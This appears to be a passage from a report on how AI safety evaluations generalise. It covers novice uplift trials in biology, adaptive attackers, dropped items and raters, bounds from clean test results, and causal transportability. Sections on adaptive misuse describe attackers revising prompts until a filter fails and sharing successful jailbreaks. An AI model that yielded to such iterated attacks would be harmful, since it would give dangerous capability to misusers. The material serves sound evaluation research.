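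The AI group made modest gains on intermediate steps. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. An analysis of all five tasks together, added after the researchers had seen the data, estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. For the core task with the highest success rate, the researchers found no sign that the benefit depended on participants' previous experience of biology. But everyone had at most two weeks of laboratory experience, so this check cannot show whether a trained person would gain more.

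The result also applies to the models of mid-2025, and METR reports that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' chat logs and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND. On one task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials. The original coding implied that 56 of them had chosen correctly, but only 29 went on to try an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

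The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore up to 41%, not 21% as originally coded. The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so 41% is probably too high for novices in general. Still, much of the failure happened before manual skill mattered. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and they expect that repeating the study could show more uplift. The 2025 result is therefore not a reassurance about current systems.

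Even a precise uplift figure would not be an estimate of danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That judgment depends on conditions outside the laboratory, including how many people want to cause an outbreak, which the trial did not measure.

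### Written tasks and people without a science background

Novices gain much more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices problems that took up to 13 hours each. Access to several AI models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The "4.16 times more accurate" in the abstract is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half.

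Of the 57 participants, ten from subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions, and a separate group of 47 with technical backgrounds did the coding tasks, usually one each. The written results therefore rest on ten people, however many questions each answered. Some participants had experience testing language models, which makes them less typical of the public but perhaps a better match for an attacker who knows little biology and a lot about chatbots.

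The study also bears on safeguards. Zhang and colleagues say that 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting sensitive information, but their analysis shows only that 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty. A participant who met a refusal, rephrased the question and moved on might never have mentioned it.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with even less experienced people. Beam is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. Its developer, Reflection, recruited 20 people with no background in science or engineering and no education beyond undergraduate level. Ten spent five hours using Beam to write a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus, and the other ten did the same with Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. An expert then scored the plans.

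Nine of the ten people using Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using Kimi K3. The mean scores were 0.4 and 6.6. Reflection concludes from these results that neither model offers "material bio uplift" to novices, but the trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show this. The design does suit Reflection's narrower question of whether Beam would add to the help already available from another free model.

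One person in the Kimi K3 group scored 56, about 85% of the group's total. Reflection treats this score as an outlier, which it is for estimating the typical novice's ability. But it may be the trial's most important result for estimating the risk of an attack, since one capable person is enough to carry one out. If one novice in 20 could do as well with Beam, a group of ten novices would include no such person about 60% of the time.

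The four trials all describe their participants as novices or non-experts, but they tested quite different people.

| Trial | Participants | Compared with | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 people, mostly undergraduates, half of them in biological fields | Internet only | Mid-2025 models did not greatly increase completion of laboratory tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 people from non-technical subjects and 47 from technical ones | Internet only | AI greatly improves novices' answers to biology problems on a computer |
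| *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* | 527 people, most with a little relevant coursework | Internet search | One model materially improved written plans in one of four domains |
| Reflection | 20 people with no science or engineering background | Another AI model | Most such people score zero with either model in five hours |

A biology student in the first trial might not qualify for the last, and someone in the last might not qualify for the third. The tasks differ as much as the people, so the fourfold odds in one trial do not contradict the null result in another. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from written and laboratory tasks, and want evaluators to report uplift separately for different groups of users. A lone actor mainly gains information, an organized group can pool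 its skills to act on that information, and an insider can get around checks that would stop an outsider.

### Why an attacker's harm rate can change after release

Even if evaluators managed to recruit a representative sample of attackers, the harm rate they measured could be wrong after release, for reasons that don't apply to most excluded groups.

When a sample has the wrong mix of users, evaluators can often correct for it by *reweighting*, which means multiplying the harm rate for each type of user by that type's share of the target population and adding the results. This works only if each type has the same harm rate after release as in the test.

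That rate has two ingredients. One is how often such users type each possible input, and the other is how likely the system is to respond to that input in a harmful way:

harm rate = sum over all inputs of (share of the users' inputs × probability that the input leads to harm)

What most users ask depends little on the system's safeguards. People ask how to lose weight in much the same words whether or not the developer has just installed a new filter. Their harm rate should therefore be fairly stable if the system stays the same, and should fall if the filter improves.

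An adversary looks for inputs that work. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes how an attacker whose attempt fails can revise the prompt, try a new framing and gradually learn the defense's limits. How often an attacker uses an input depends on how likely it is to succeed, so changing the defense changes what the attacker types. The harm rate from the test is measured on inputs that the attacker will drop as soon as they stop working, so it may not hold after release, even for the same attackers.

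In a hypothetical test, a filter blocks 990 of 1,000 harmful prompts, a failure rate of 1%. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, even without learning from the failures. If the attacker posts the successful prompt online, other people can get through on their first attempt. If the developer sees the post and blocks the prompt, their success rate drops again. The failure rate after release may therefore differ from the measured 1% at every point.

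Experiments with automated attackers show the same pattern. *Self-Evolving Defense* reports that a guard that almost completely stopped a fixed attack failed in about a third of cases once the attacker adapted to it. According to *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), attackers have repeatedly broken defenses that looked robust against a fixed set of attacks. It therefore tests all but one of its defenses against attackers who know which defense they face. The researchers could not test the remaining defense this way within their budget.

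A defense can help even against attackers who adapt to it. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) gave an automated attacker three rounds to refine its attacks against the finished version of a guard for AI agents. The guard still lowered the attacks' success rate in all six risk categories. For privacy, the rate fell from 43.3% without the guard to 8.3% with it, but in the hardest category it fell only from 53.3% to 43.3%. An attacker with more rounds might do better.

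Adversaries can also change their goal. Trials assign a task, usually one that represents a whole field, while an attacker can pick whichever route looks easiest. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, and that security professionals therefore risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience. If they are right, a high failure rate on a demanding procedure is weak evidence that someone free to choose an easier one would fail.

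Hong and colleagues avoided part of this problem by turning off the models' safety classifiers, so their participants did not have to evade them. Such a test measures what people can do with the system's help once they get it, which depends less on how well current filters stop attackers. After finding uplift in the radiological scenario of the 527-person trial, Amazon's researchers retrained the model and updated its content filter, and follow-up tests no longer exceeded their thresholds. Because that result depends partly on the filter, it is good evidence about people who use the model as those participants did, but weaker evidence about someone determined to get past the new filter.

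### Misusers who do not adapt

This argument applies to persistent and fairly skilled attackers, and many people who misuse AI are probably neither. They give up when a request is refused, or they accept a poor answer. Their inputs don't depend much on the defenses, so a harm rate measured before release can be a reasonable guide to their behavior.

The trials give this view some support. In Hong's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even after four hours of training, although doing so might have helped them find out what had gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that the models working alone often did better than novices using them. If paid volunteers leave this much of a system's ability unused, many people acting on impulse will too.

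Casual users may account for most of the harm from common, less serious kinds of misuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people try to get a chatbot to write a fraudulent email. If 9,900 of them try once and 1% succeed, that makes 99 successes. If the other 100 keep trying until 63% of them succeed, that adds 63. The casual users produce most of the emails, so a developer who wants to reduce fraud learns a lot from their average success rate.

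But casual users can copy methods that persistent users find. If one of the 100 publishes a prompt that works half the time and all 9,900 casual users copy it, their successes rise from 99 to 4,950 without any gain in skill. Their harm rate is stable only while successful methods remain hard to find. The average is also a poor guide to rare disasters, because the few who persist are likely to be the ones capable of using what they get.

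### Average-case, named-actor and worst-case claims

A developer who says that a model is "safe against misuse" could mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

An *average-case claim* concerns the harm rate over a set of inputs, such as last month's conversations or a collection of test prompts. For example, Reflection reports that Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests in a benchmark that presented each request once. This is an average over prompts that the benchmark's designers wrote, and Reflection notes that it does not show that Beam can withstand adaptive attacks over several turns. An average-case claim can predict the volume of ordinary misuse if the inputs stay similar, and it lets developers compare models consistently.

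A second option is to make a claim about a named class of actor, specifying the attacker's skill, resources, time and knowledge of the defenses. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that uplift studies begin by explicitly describing the actor and their motives and resources, because what counts as uplift depends on them. Hong's trial could support a claim of this type. It gave people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, and those with access to mid-2025 models did not complete the core tasks significantly more often than those with only the internet. A claim about "novices" that omitted these conditions would extend the result to people the trial did not test.

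Such a claim can include adaptation. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) tests detectors of online influence campaigns by freezing each detector and training new simulated attackers against it for 100 rounds, from three different starting points. The best detector missed between 18% and 23% of the activity it was meant to catch, depending on the starting point. Another, which had not trained against adapting attackers, missed up to 81%. These rates are interpretable because the paper states how many rounds the attackers had, and an attacker with 10,000 rounds would be a different class of actor.

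A *worst-case claim* covers every attacker within some limits. Failed attacks cannot prove such a claim, however many there are, because the next attacker may try something new and a single success would refute it. The detector study reports the "worst case" over its three starting points, which is useful but far from a limit on all possible attackers. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk, partly because later models and specialized tools could help novices more.

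Developers can get closer to a worst-case claim by giving skilled people plenty of time, the best available tools and the model with its safeguards removed. If they cannot complete a dangerous task, ordinary attackers probably can't either. But this conclusion may become outdated because, as METR points out, outsiders can take months to build tools that make a model more useful.

Worst-case claims are harder to support for open-weight models, because users can retrain them and the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. Chan and colleagues describe a biological model whose developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers later retrained it on data about such viruses and restored a modest part of the missing ability. A worst-case claim about an open-weight model has to cover both the version the developer tested and the versions other people will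 make from it.

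## Rare cases, filtered items and lost participants

Attackers and people in crisis are missing from most evaluations because researchers excluded them or could not recruit them. Other gaps arise without an eligibility rule. A researcher may delete a confusing prompt or discard a careless rater's answers, a volunteer may not sign up, or a small group may contribute so few cases that the test could hardly detect harm to it.

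### Items that raters disagree about

To score a classifier, researchers need a right answer for each item, usually the majority vote of several human raters. They sometimes drop items on which the raters disagree. *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025), which tests whether models can spot toxic sentences in reviews of scientific papers, kept only sentences on which all the raters agreed. This was for a sensible reason, since toxicity has no formal definition and inconsistent labels make scores hard to interpret.

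Results in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) show how much such a filter can inflate accuracy. The study used HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 posts, each labeled by three raters as hate speech, offensive or normal. A classifier trained on the majority votes correctly classified 80.1% of the posts on which all raters agreed and 57.9% of the rest. About half of the test posts were contested, so its overall accuracy was 69.1%. A researcher who kept only the unanimous posts would have reported an accuracy 11 percentage points higher.

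Some of this gap comes from the labels, because a two-to-one vote could easily go the other way with three different raters. Carelessness is a less likely explanation, because the raters also highlighted the words that justified their choice, and 73% of the pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive highlighted substantially overlapping words.

Systems that classify text do worse on items that raters disagree about. Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, had five people relabel 1,173 tweets from a 2020 competition in detecting offensive language. The competing systems averaged an F1 score of 91.5 on tweets with a unanimous label, 81.7 where one rater dissented and 65.6 where two did. Three quarters of the tweets were unanimous, which probably explains much of the systems' success. But the researchers estimate that raters would also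 agree unanimously on 69% of a large pool of tweets about three political and social topics, so the competition's mix may have been fairly realistic.

Dropping items can also make a test more accurate. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. Nine tasks had an official answer that contradicted the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the share that agents completed on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged over 13 models. The agents must therefore have completed only 1.6% of the faulty tasks on all five attempts.

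An agent is very unlikely to pass a task whose official answer is wrong, so the higher figure is probably the better measure of ability. It may be slightly too high, because Kirgis and colleagues started their search with tasks that almost every agent failed, which made them less likely to find faulty tasks that agents passed. Real customers are also sometimes ambiguous, so a test that leaves out such customers is easier than the job.

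A filter can also distort comparisons between models. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of automated safety tests for small language models, found that "ambiguous" labels were concentrated on harder prompts and low-quality replies. They were also more common for older models and models without instruction training. Dropping ambiguous replies would therefore remove a larger share of replies from these models than from others.

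*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) shows how to check for this problem. It collected 12,150 replies from 27 models to prompts designed to defeat their safeguards, and excluded 167 (1.4%) because of technical errors. One model accounted for 100 of these exclusions, or 22% of its replies, mostly because the prompts were too long for it. The models' exclusion rates did not correlate significantly with their safety results. With only 27 models, this check could miss a moderate correlation, but readers can still see which models' results to treat with caution.

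Test designers sometimes leave out questions because a product's filter would block them. For *SafetyBench*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2023) removed questions with highly sensitive keywords from one Chinese version of the test so that they could evaluate commercial models with strict filters. The omission matters little while a product blocks such questions, but it matters more if the company later loosens the filter, because the score doesn't measure how the model would answer them.

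### Raters who are removed or drop out

Researchers also discard raters. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 Americans to judge the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. They removed 19 for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The removals included 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, so a balanced panel became 55% female. If men and women judge safety differently, this shifted the average rating. The published data include the discarded raters, so anyone can calculate the results with or without them.

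Some quality checks depend on the ratings themselves. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected judgments of AI-generated images, and the correct answer to its attention checks was "Not at all harmful". A rater who clicked that answer every time would pass, so the researchers manually reviewed anyone who had chosen "Not harmful" more than 35 times. This rule puts careful raters who find few images harmful at more risk of removal than careful raters who find many. Removing too many careful raters who find few images harmful would make the images look more harmful than people think they are. Reviewers could keep a rater who had written thoughtful comments, which reduces the problem, but only for raters who write comments.

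Removing raters can also remove items. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about well-being, excluded raters who failed two of the three attention checks in a batch of 30 posts. It then kept only posts that still had four ratings from each of the two groups being compared. This does little harm if carelessness is unrelated to the posts, but it would matter if upsetting batches made people lose concentration or quit.

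People may also refuse to rate disturbing material. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) treat refusals, failed checks and abandoned tasks as one problem, in which the chance of getting a rating depends on both the rater and the content. In PRISM, another set of chatbot conversations, 104 of 1,500 people (6.9%) completed the background survey but never rated anything.

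Guerdan and colleagues simulated such losses together with differences between the evaluation sample and the target population. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true average in 95% of simulations, but in those based on PRISM and on Aroyo and colleagues' data, intervals around the simple average of the ratings almost never did. The simulations varied several things at once, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of dropout. Collecting more ratings in the same way would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

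### Developers who would not work without AI

METR (2026) lost participants for a different reason when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programming. This matters for safety because faster programming could accelerate AI development. In METR's first experiment, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). A second experiment began in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

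By then, many developers did not want to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks to avoid doing them without it. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

Tasks took returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new developers 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR believes these figures probably understate the benefit, because the missing people and tasks are those AI would help most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI saves 5% of the time on 70 tasks and 50% on another 30 of the same length. The true average saving is 18.5%, but if developers withhold those 30 tasks, the measured saving is 5%.

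Random assignment cannot correct this, since it makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that developers submit. Even among those tasks, some developers were less likely to finish one if they had to do it without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. If developers gave up on the slowest of these, working without AI would look faster than it was.

Developers withheld tasks on which they expected AI to help, so the measured speedup is probably too low. The size of this bias is unclear because METR's earlier study found such expectations unreliable. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates a speedup of about 20%, compared with 6% overall in METR's data, but its author deliberately chose assumptions that favor a high estimate.

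METR is considering shorter experiments with better pay, and tasks chosen by the researchers. Choosing the tasks would stop developers from withholding work, but they could still refuse to take part. METR could also assign each developer to work either always or never with AI, but it expects that more developers would then refuse.

Uplift trials in biology could lose participants in the same way. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone who refused random assignment, which would rule out people unwilling to spend eight weeks in a laboratory without a chatbot. If such people benefit most from AI, excluding them makes a productivity tool look less useful and a potentially dangerous model look safer.

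### What no failures in n trials can rule out

A group can be in the sample and still be too small for the test to detect harm to it. Suppose a test of n prompts produces no harmful replies, and each prompt independently has the same probability p of producing one. The probability of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the harm rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

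Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench, the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 0.6% on its harm rate. A model with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. The true rate may be anywhere below the bound, including zero. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

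If a group accounts for 5% of those prompts, it has only 26, and its bound is about 11%. A model that harmed this group in one conversation out of ten would still have a 6% chance of showing no harm on those 26 prompts.

The same calculation applies to people. The Woebot trial had no serious adverse events, and 81 participants used the generative version. If the researchers had complete information on all 81, the upper bound on the rate of serious adverse events among people who pass the trial's screening is 3.6%, or about one user in 28 over two weeks.

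### Kaur's analysis of clean results

The rule of three gives the harm rates that a clean result makes implausible. Kaur also calculates how far the result should shift belief between an elevated rate, p, and half that rate. Kaur chose half because a 50% reduction is the improvement most often claimed in safety reports.

For p = 1% and 520 prompts, the probability of a clean result is 0.99^520, or 0.54%, if the harm rate is 1%. If the rate is 0.5%, the probability is 0.995^520, or 7.4%. A clean result is therefore 13.7 times as likely under the lower rate, so it should multiply the odds in favor of that rate by 13.7. Kaur expresses this *likelihood ratio* in bits by taking its logarithm to base 2, so that each bit doubles the odds. A ratio of 13.7 is 3.8 bits.

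The table repeats the calculation for rarer harms. The last column shows how confident a person who began at 50% should be in the lower rate after a clean result.

| Elevated rate p | Chance of a clean result at p | Chance at half of p | Evidence | Confidence in the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.54% | 7.4% | 3.8 bits | 93% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.38 bits | 56% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 0.04 bits | 51% |

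A model with a 1% harm rate would produce about five harmful replies in 520, so seeing none would be surprising. At 0.01%, the expected number is 0.05. A clean result is then by far the most likely outcome whether or not the developer has halved the rate, so it is weak evidence of whether it has. Choosing a reduction other than half would make little difference. Even compared with a model that never causes harm, a clean result provides less than 0.08 bits of evidence against a rate of 0.01%.

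When a harm is rare, a single harmful reply is much more informative than a clean result. If the elevated rate is 0.01%, one harmful reply in 520 provides 0.96 bits of evidence for that rate, about 26 times as much as a clean result provides against it. If the elevated rate is 1%, one harmful reply in 520 favors the lower rate, because about five would be expected at the higher one.

Larger tests help, but the number of prompts needed grows in proportion to the harm's rarity. A clean test needs 458 prompts to shift the odds tenfold at a rate of 1%, 4,602 at 0.1% and 46,049 at 0.01%. Kaur therefore argues that developers should not rely on ever larger benchmarks for the rarest harms.

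Skilled testers who search for failures can provide much stronger evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a testing campaign would find harm in 90% of attempts against an unsafe model and 10% against an acceptable one. One campaign that finds nothing provides 3.2 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable, as much as about 4,400 fixed prompts would provide at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign would instead find harm in 85% of attempts against the acceptable model, even five campaigns that find nothing would provide less evidence than that single campaign. To measure the success rate against an unsafe model, a developer would need to run the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous ability, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports doing so.

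Both the rule of three and the likelihood ratio assume independent trials. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of prompts by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 520 prompts then count as about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.6% to about 2%. Kaur treats this as a rough correction and recommends modeling the clustering for the published figure.

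Repeated replies to one prompt are not independent. Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts, and its model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of the prompts had led to a reply more harmful than a standard refusal. That is a rate per prompt, but users receive individual replies, and Kaur points out that nobody can calculate the rate per reply from the published numbers.

### Testing more people from rare groups

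Evaluators can learn more about a rare group by *oversampling* it, or giving it a larger share of the test than it has in the target population. The table compares two ways of dividing 520 prompts when the group makes up 5% of users, assuming independent trials and no failures.

| Prompts from the rare group | Upper bound for the group | Upper bound for other users | Upper bound for all users |
|---|---|---|---|
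| 26 | 10.9% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 260 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Oversampling makes the bound for the rare group about ten times as tight and the bound for everyone else about twice as loose. This is usually worthwhile if the group is at higher risk. Without oversampling, the evaluator would need 5,200 prompts to get a bound of 1.1% for the group.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) studied language models that judge whether an AI agent has followed a safety policy. It tested whether their verdicts changed when the policy was reworded but kept the same meaning. In one benchmark, about 10% of cases were ambiguous, with strict and lenient human labels that differed. A random sample of 300 would have included about 30 of these, too few to analyze separately, so the study oversampled them, selecting 150 ambiguous cases and 150 clear ones.

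An overall figure from such a sample has to weight each group by its share of the full benchmark. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rewording changes 20% of verdicts on ambiguous cases and 4% on clear ones. The average is 12% in a sample split evenly between the two, but if ambiguous cases make up 10% of the benchmark, the correct figure is 5.6%. Weighting also affects one of the study's main results. Weng and colleagues report that 18% to 43% of the verdicts that changed after a harmless rewording were on clear cases. That share would be higher in the full benchmark, which has about nine clear cases for every ambiguous one.

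Leonardelli and colleagues used five classifiers to select a sample with many offensive and contested tweets from a pool of 400,000. Human raters found 31% of the sample offensive. When the researchers weighted each type of tweet by its share of the original pool, that estimate fell to 11.4%. The share of tweets that split the raters three to two fell from 28% to 12%.

Oversampling requires a way to recognize members of the group before the test. The indicator can be imperfect. Agreement among the five classifiers, for example, correlated only moderately with agreement among the human raters (0.51). But researchers cannot recruit more people who conceal suicidal thoughts on a screening questionnaire by looking for high scores, because those people are grouped with the low-risk participants.

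## When a result can be carried to another population

Evaluators often can't test more people. They have a finished test and a few facts about the deployment population, such as its ages or languages, and want to calculate what the test would have found there. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when this is possible. In *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations* (2014), they complain that earlier writing on the subject listed what might go wrong but rarely stated what would have to be true for a result to carry over. They write that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Their own method is to show the assumptions in a diagram.

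### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Suppose older people are more likely to take a drug and also more likely to have a side effect. The diagram then has arrows from age to the drug, from age to the side effect, and from the drug to the side effect. Leaving out an arrow, such as one from eye color to the side effect, is a claim that the first variable has no direct effect on the second. A dashed arc between two variables represents an unmeasured common cause.

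P(y|x) is the probability of outcome y among people who take treatment x. P(y|do(x)) is the probability of y if researchers gave x to everyone. The two can differ a lot. For example, people who turn to a chatbot for comfort may be lonelier than those who don't, so a high rate of distress among users doesn't show that the chatbot caused it. Researchers represent do(x) in a diagram by deleting every arrow that points into the treatment and setting the treatment to x, leaving everything else unchanged. Random assignment does the same in an experiment, because a coin toss replaces people's own reasons for choosing.

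A *selection diagram* covers two populations at once. It adds a square node, labeled S, wherever the populations may differ. A square pointing at age means the two populations may have different ages. The absence of a square pointing at the side effect means people of the same age who take the same drug are assumed to run the same risk in both populations. These missing squares allow a result to carry over. If squares pointed at every variable, a trial in one population would reveal nothing about the other.

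### Los Angeles and New York

Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a randomized trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to apply to New York, where researchers can observe people but not experiment on them. They write P for probabilities in Los Angeles and P* for those in New York.

Suppose first that New Yorkers are older, that age changes the drug's effect, and that the cities differ in no other relevant way. The correct formula averages the age-specific results over New York's ages:

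P*(y|do(x)) = sum over z of P(y|do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here z is an age group and P*(z) is its share of New York's population. Suppose the drug causes a side effect in 2% of people under 60 and 8% of people 60 or over. Suppose also that half of the people in Los Angeles and three quarters of the people in New York are 60 or over. The rate is then 5% in Los Angeles and 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 8% = 6.5% in New York.

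Now suppose that nobody recorded age, and z is instead whether a person speaks the language well. Proficiency has no effect on the drug or the side effect, but older people tend to be more proficient, so it is a proxy for age. In Los Angeles, 20% of younger people and 80% of older people are proficient, or 50% overall. The side effect occurs in 6.8% of proficient people and 3.2% of the others, only because proficient people are older on average. In New York, 65% are proficient.

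If the two cities have the same mix of ages and young New Yorkers simply learn the language sooner, the trial's result carries over unchanged:

P*(y|do(x)) = P(y|do(x))

But New York might also have more proficient people because it has more older people. The table compares the two explanations.

| Why more New Yorkers are proficient (invented numbers) | Result carried over unchanged | Result reweighted by proficiency | True rate in New York |
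|---|---|---|---|
| Half of younger people are proficient, and the age mix is the same | 5.0% | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Three quarters of the population is older | 5.0% | 5.5% | 6.5% |

The right adjustment depends on why the populations differ, and a researcher who sees only proficiency can't tell why, because the data are the same in both rows. Reweighting introduces an error where there was none if young people learn sooner, and corrects only about a third of the error if the population is older.

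Evaluators of chatbots mostly have to rely on proxies, such as country, device or message length. Reweighting a harm rate by message length could make the estimate less accurate if people in a new market write shorter messages because they type on phones. It might help a little if they write shorter messages because they are younger, but finding out their ages would be better.

The third possibility is that z lies on the path from treatment to outcome, as high potassium does when spironolactone causes a death. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of people who take such a drug in a trial develop high potassium. Of these, 20% die, compared with 1% of the others, so the death rate on the drug is 2.9%. People in the target population are more susceptible, and 30% of those who take the drug develop high potassium. The formula is now:

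P*(y|do(x)) = sum over z of P(y|do(x), z) × P*(z|x)

The weight P*(z|x) is the share of people *on the drug* in the target population who have each potassium level. This gives 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1% = 6.7%. If only a tenth of the population takes the drug, high potassium might affect only 12% of the whole population. The formula for age would use that share and give 3.3%, less than half the correct figure.

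The formula for potassium also needs stronger assumptions than the one for age, and those assumptions would probably have failed in Ontario. Doctors decide who gets spironolactone, so the patients who take it may differ in their potassium for reasons other than the drug. Weak kidneys may also raise both potassium and the risk of death, so the same potassium level may not be equally dangerous in both populations. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that a second randomized experiment in the target population, measuring only z (here, potassium), would solve the problem of doctors choosing who takes the drug. That can be much cheaper than repeating the trial, because potassium rises within weeks and deaths take years to count. With a chatbot, z might be hours of use per day, which a short trial could measure.

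### When no formula exists

*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure that takes a selection diagram and returns a transport formula if one exists. If none exists, the procedure returns the part of the diagram that rules it out. In the simplest diagram with no formula, a hidden trait influences both the treatment and the outcome, and a square, which marks where the populations may differ, points at the outcome.

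Their proof uses an example small enough to check by hand. Half of all people have the hidden trait. When people choose for themselves, those with the trait take the treatment and those without it don't. In Los Angeles, the only people harmed are those with the trait who go untreated and those without it who are treated, so in a trial there, half of each group is harmed. In New York, where people are only observed, everyone is harmed. This could be because the Los Angeles rule is reversed in New York, or because everyone in New York is harmed whether or not they take the treatment. If all New Yorkers took the treatment, half would be harmed under the first explanation and all of them under the second. Both explanations fit every observation in New York and every possible experiment in Los Angeles, so a larger trial in Los Angeles couldn't show which is right.

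Combining several studies can sometimes give a result for the target population that no single study could. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, objects that ordinary meta-analysis averages "apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". He proposes taking from each study only the part that carries over to the target population, and combining these parts. For example, one trial might provide the effect of a chatbot on hours of use, and another the effect of long use on sleep.

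This theory deals with populations that differ on their own, whereas exclusion criteria create differences through researchers' choices about whom to admit. If researchers select people by a characteristic they had before the test, such as age, the age formula can still work, but only for ages in the sample, because the trial provides no value of P(y|do(x), z) to put into the sum for an excluded age group. Selection that depends on the outcome does more damage because it distorts the results for the people who remain. In the carvedilol trials, for example, researchers dropped patients who reacted badly before counting began.

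### Exchangeability

The age formula relies on the age-specific results being the same in both populations. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, define it for a trial and a target population of people who did not take part. In the notation used here, it is:

E[Y^x | z, in the sample] = E[Y^x | z, in the target population]

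Y^x is the outcome a person would have if they used system x, E means the average, and z now stands for the full list of measured characteristics. The equation must hold for every combination of characteristics found in the target population. When the outcome is a harm that either happens or doesn't, the average is the harm rate. Exchangeability then means that, among people who are alike on z, those outside the sample would be harmed at the same rate as those in it if both used the system. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) makes the stronger assumption that participation is unrelated to the whole distribution of outcomes, but equal averages are enough for a harm rate.

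The sample alone cannot verify exchangeability, because the condition involves people whose outcomes nobody recorded. Suppose a test finds a harm rate of 1% among 30-year-olds with no psychiatric history. Similar people who declined to take part might have a rate of 1% or 5%, and the test results would look the same either way. A larger sample would only make the 1% estimate more precise, and random assignment only makes the groups within a trial comparable with each other. Showing that participants and non-participants have similar ages and incomes isn't enough either, because those of the same age and income may still differ in other ways that affect the outcome.

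Outcomes from the target population could reveal a failure, which is one reason to keep measuring after release. Positivity is easier to check, at least in principle, because evaluators can look for kinds of people missing from the sample.

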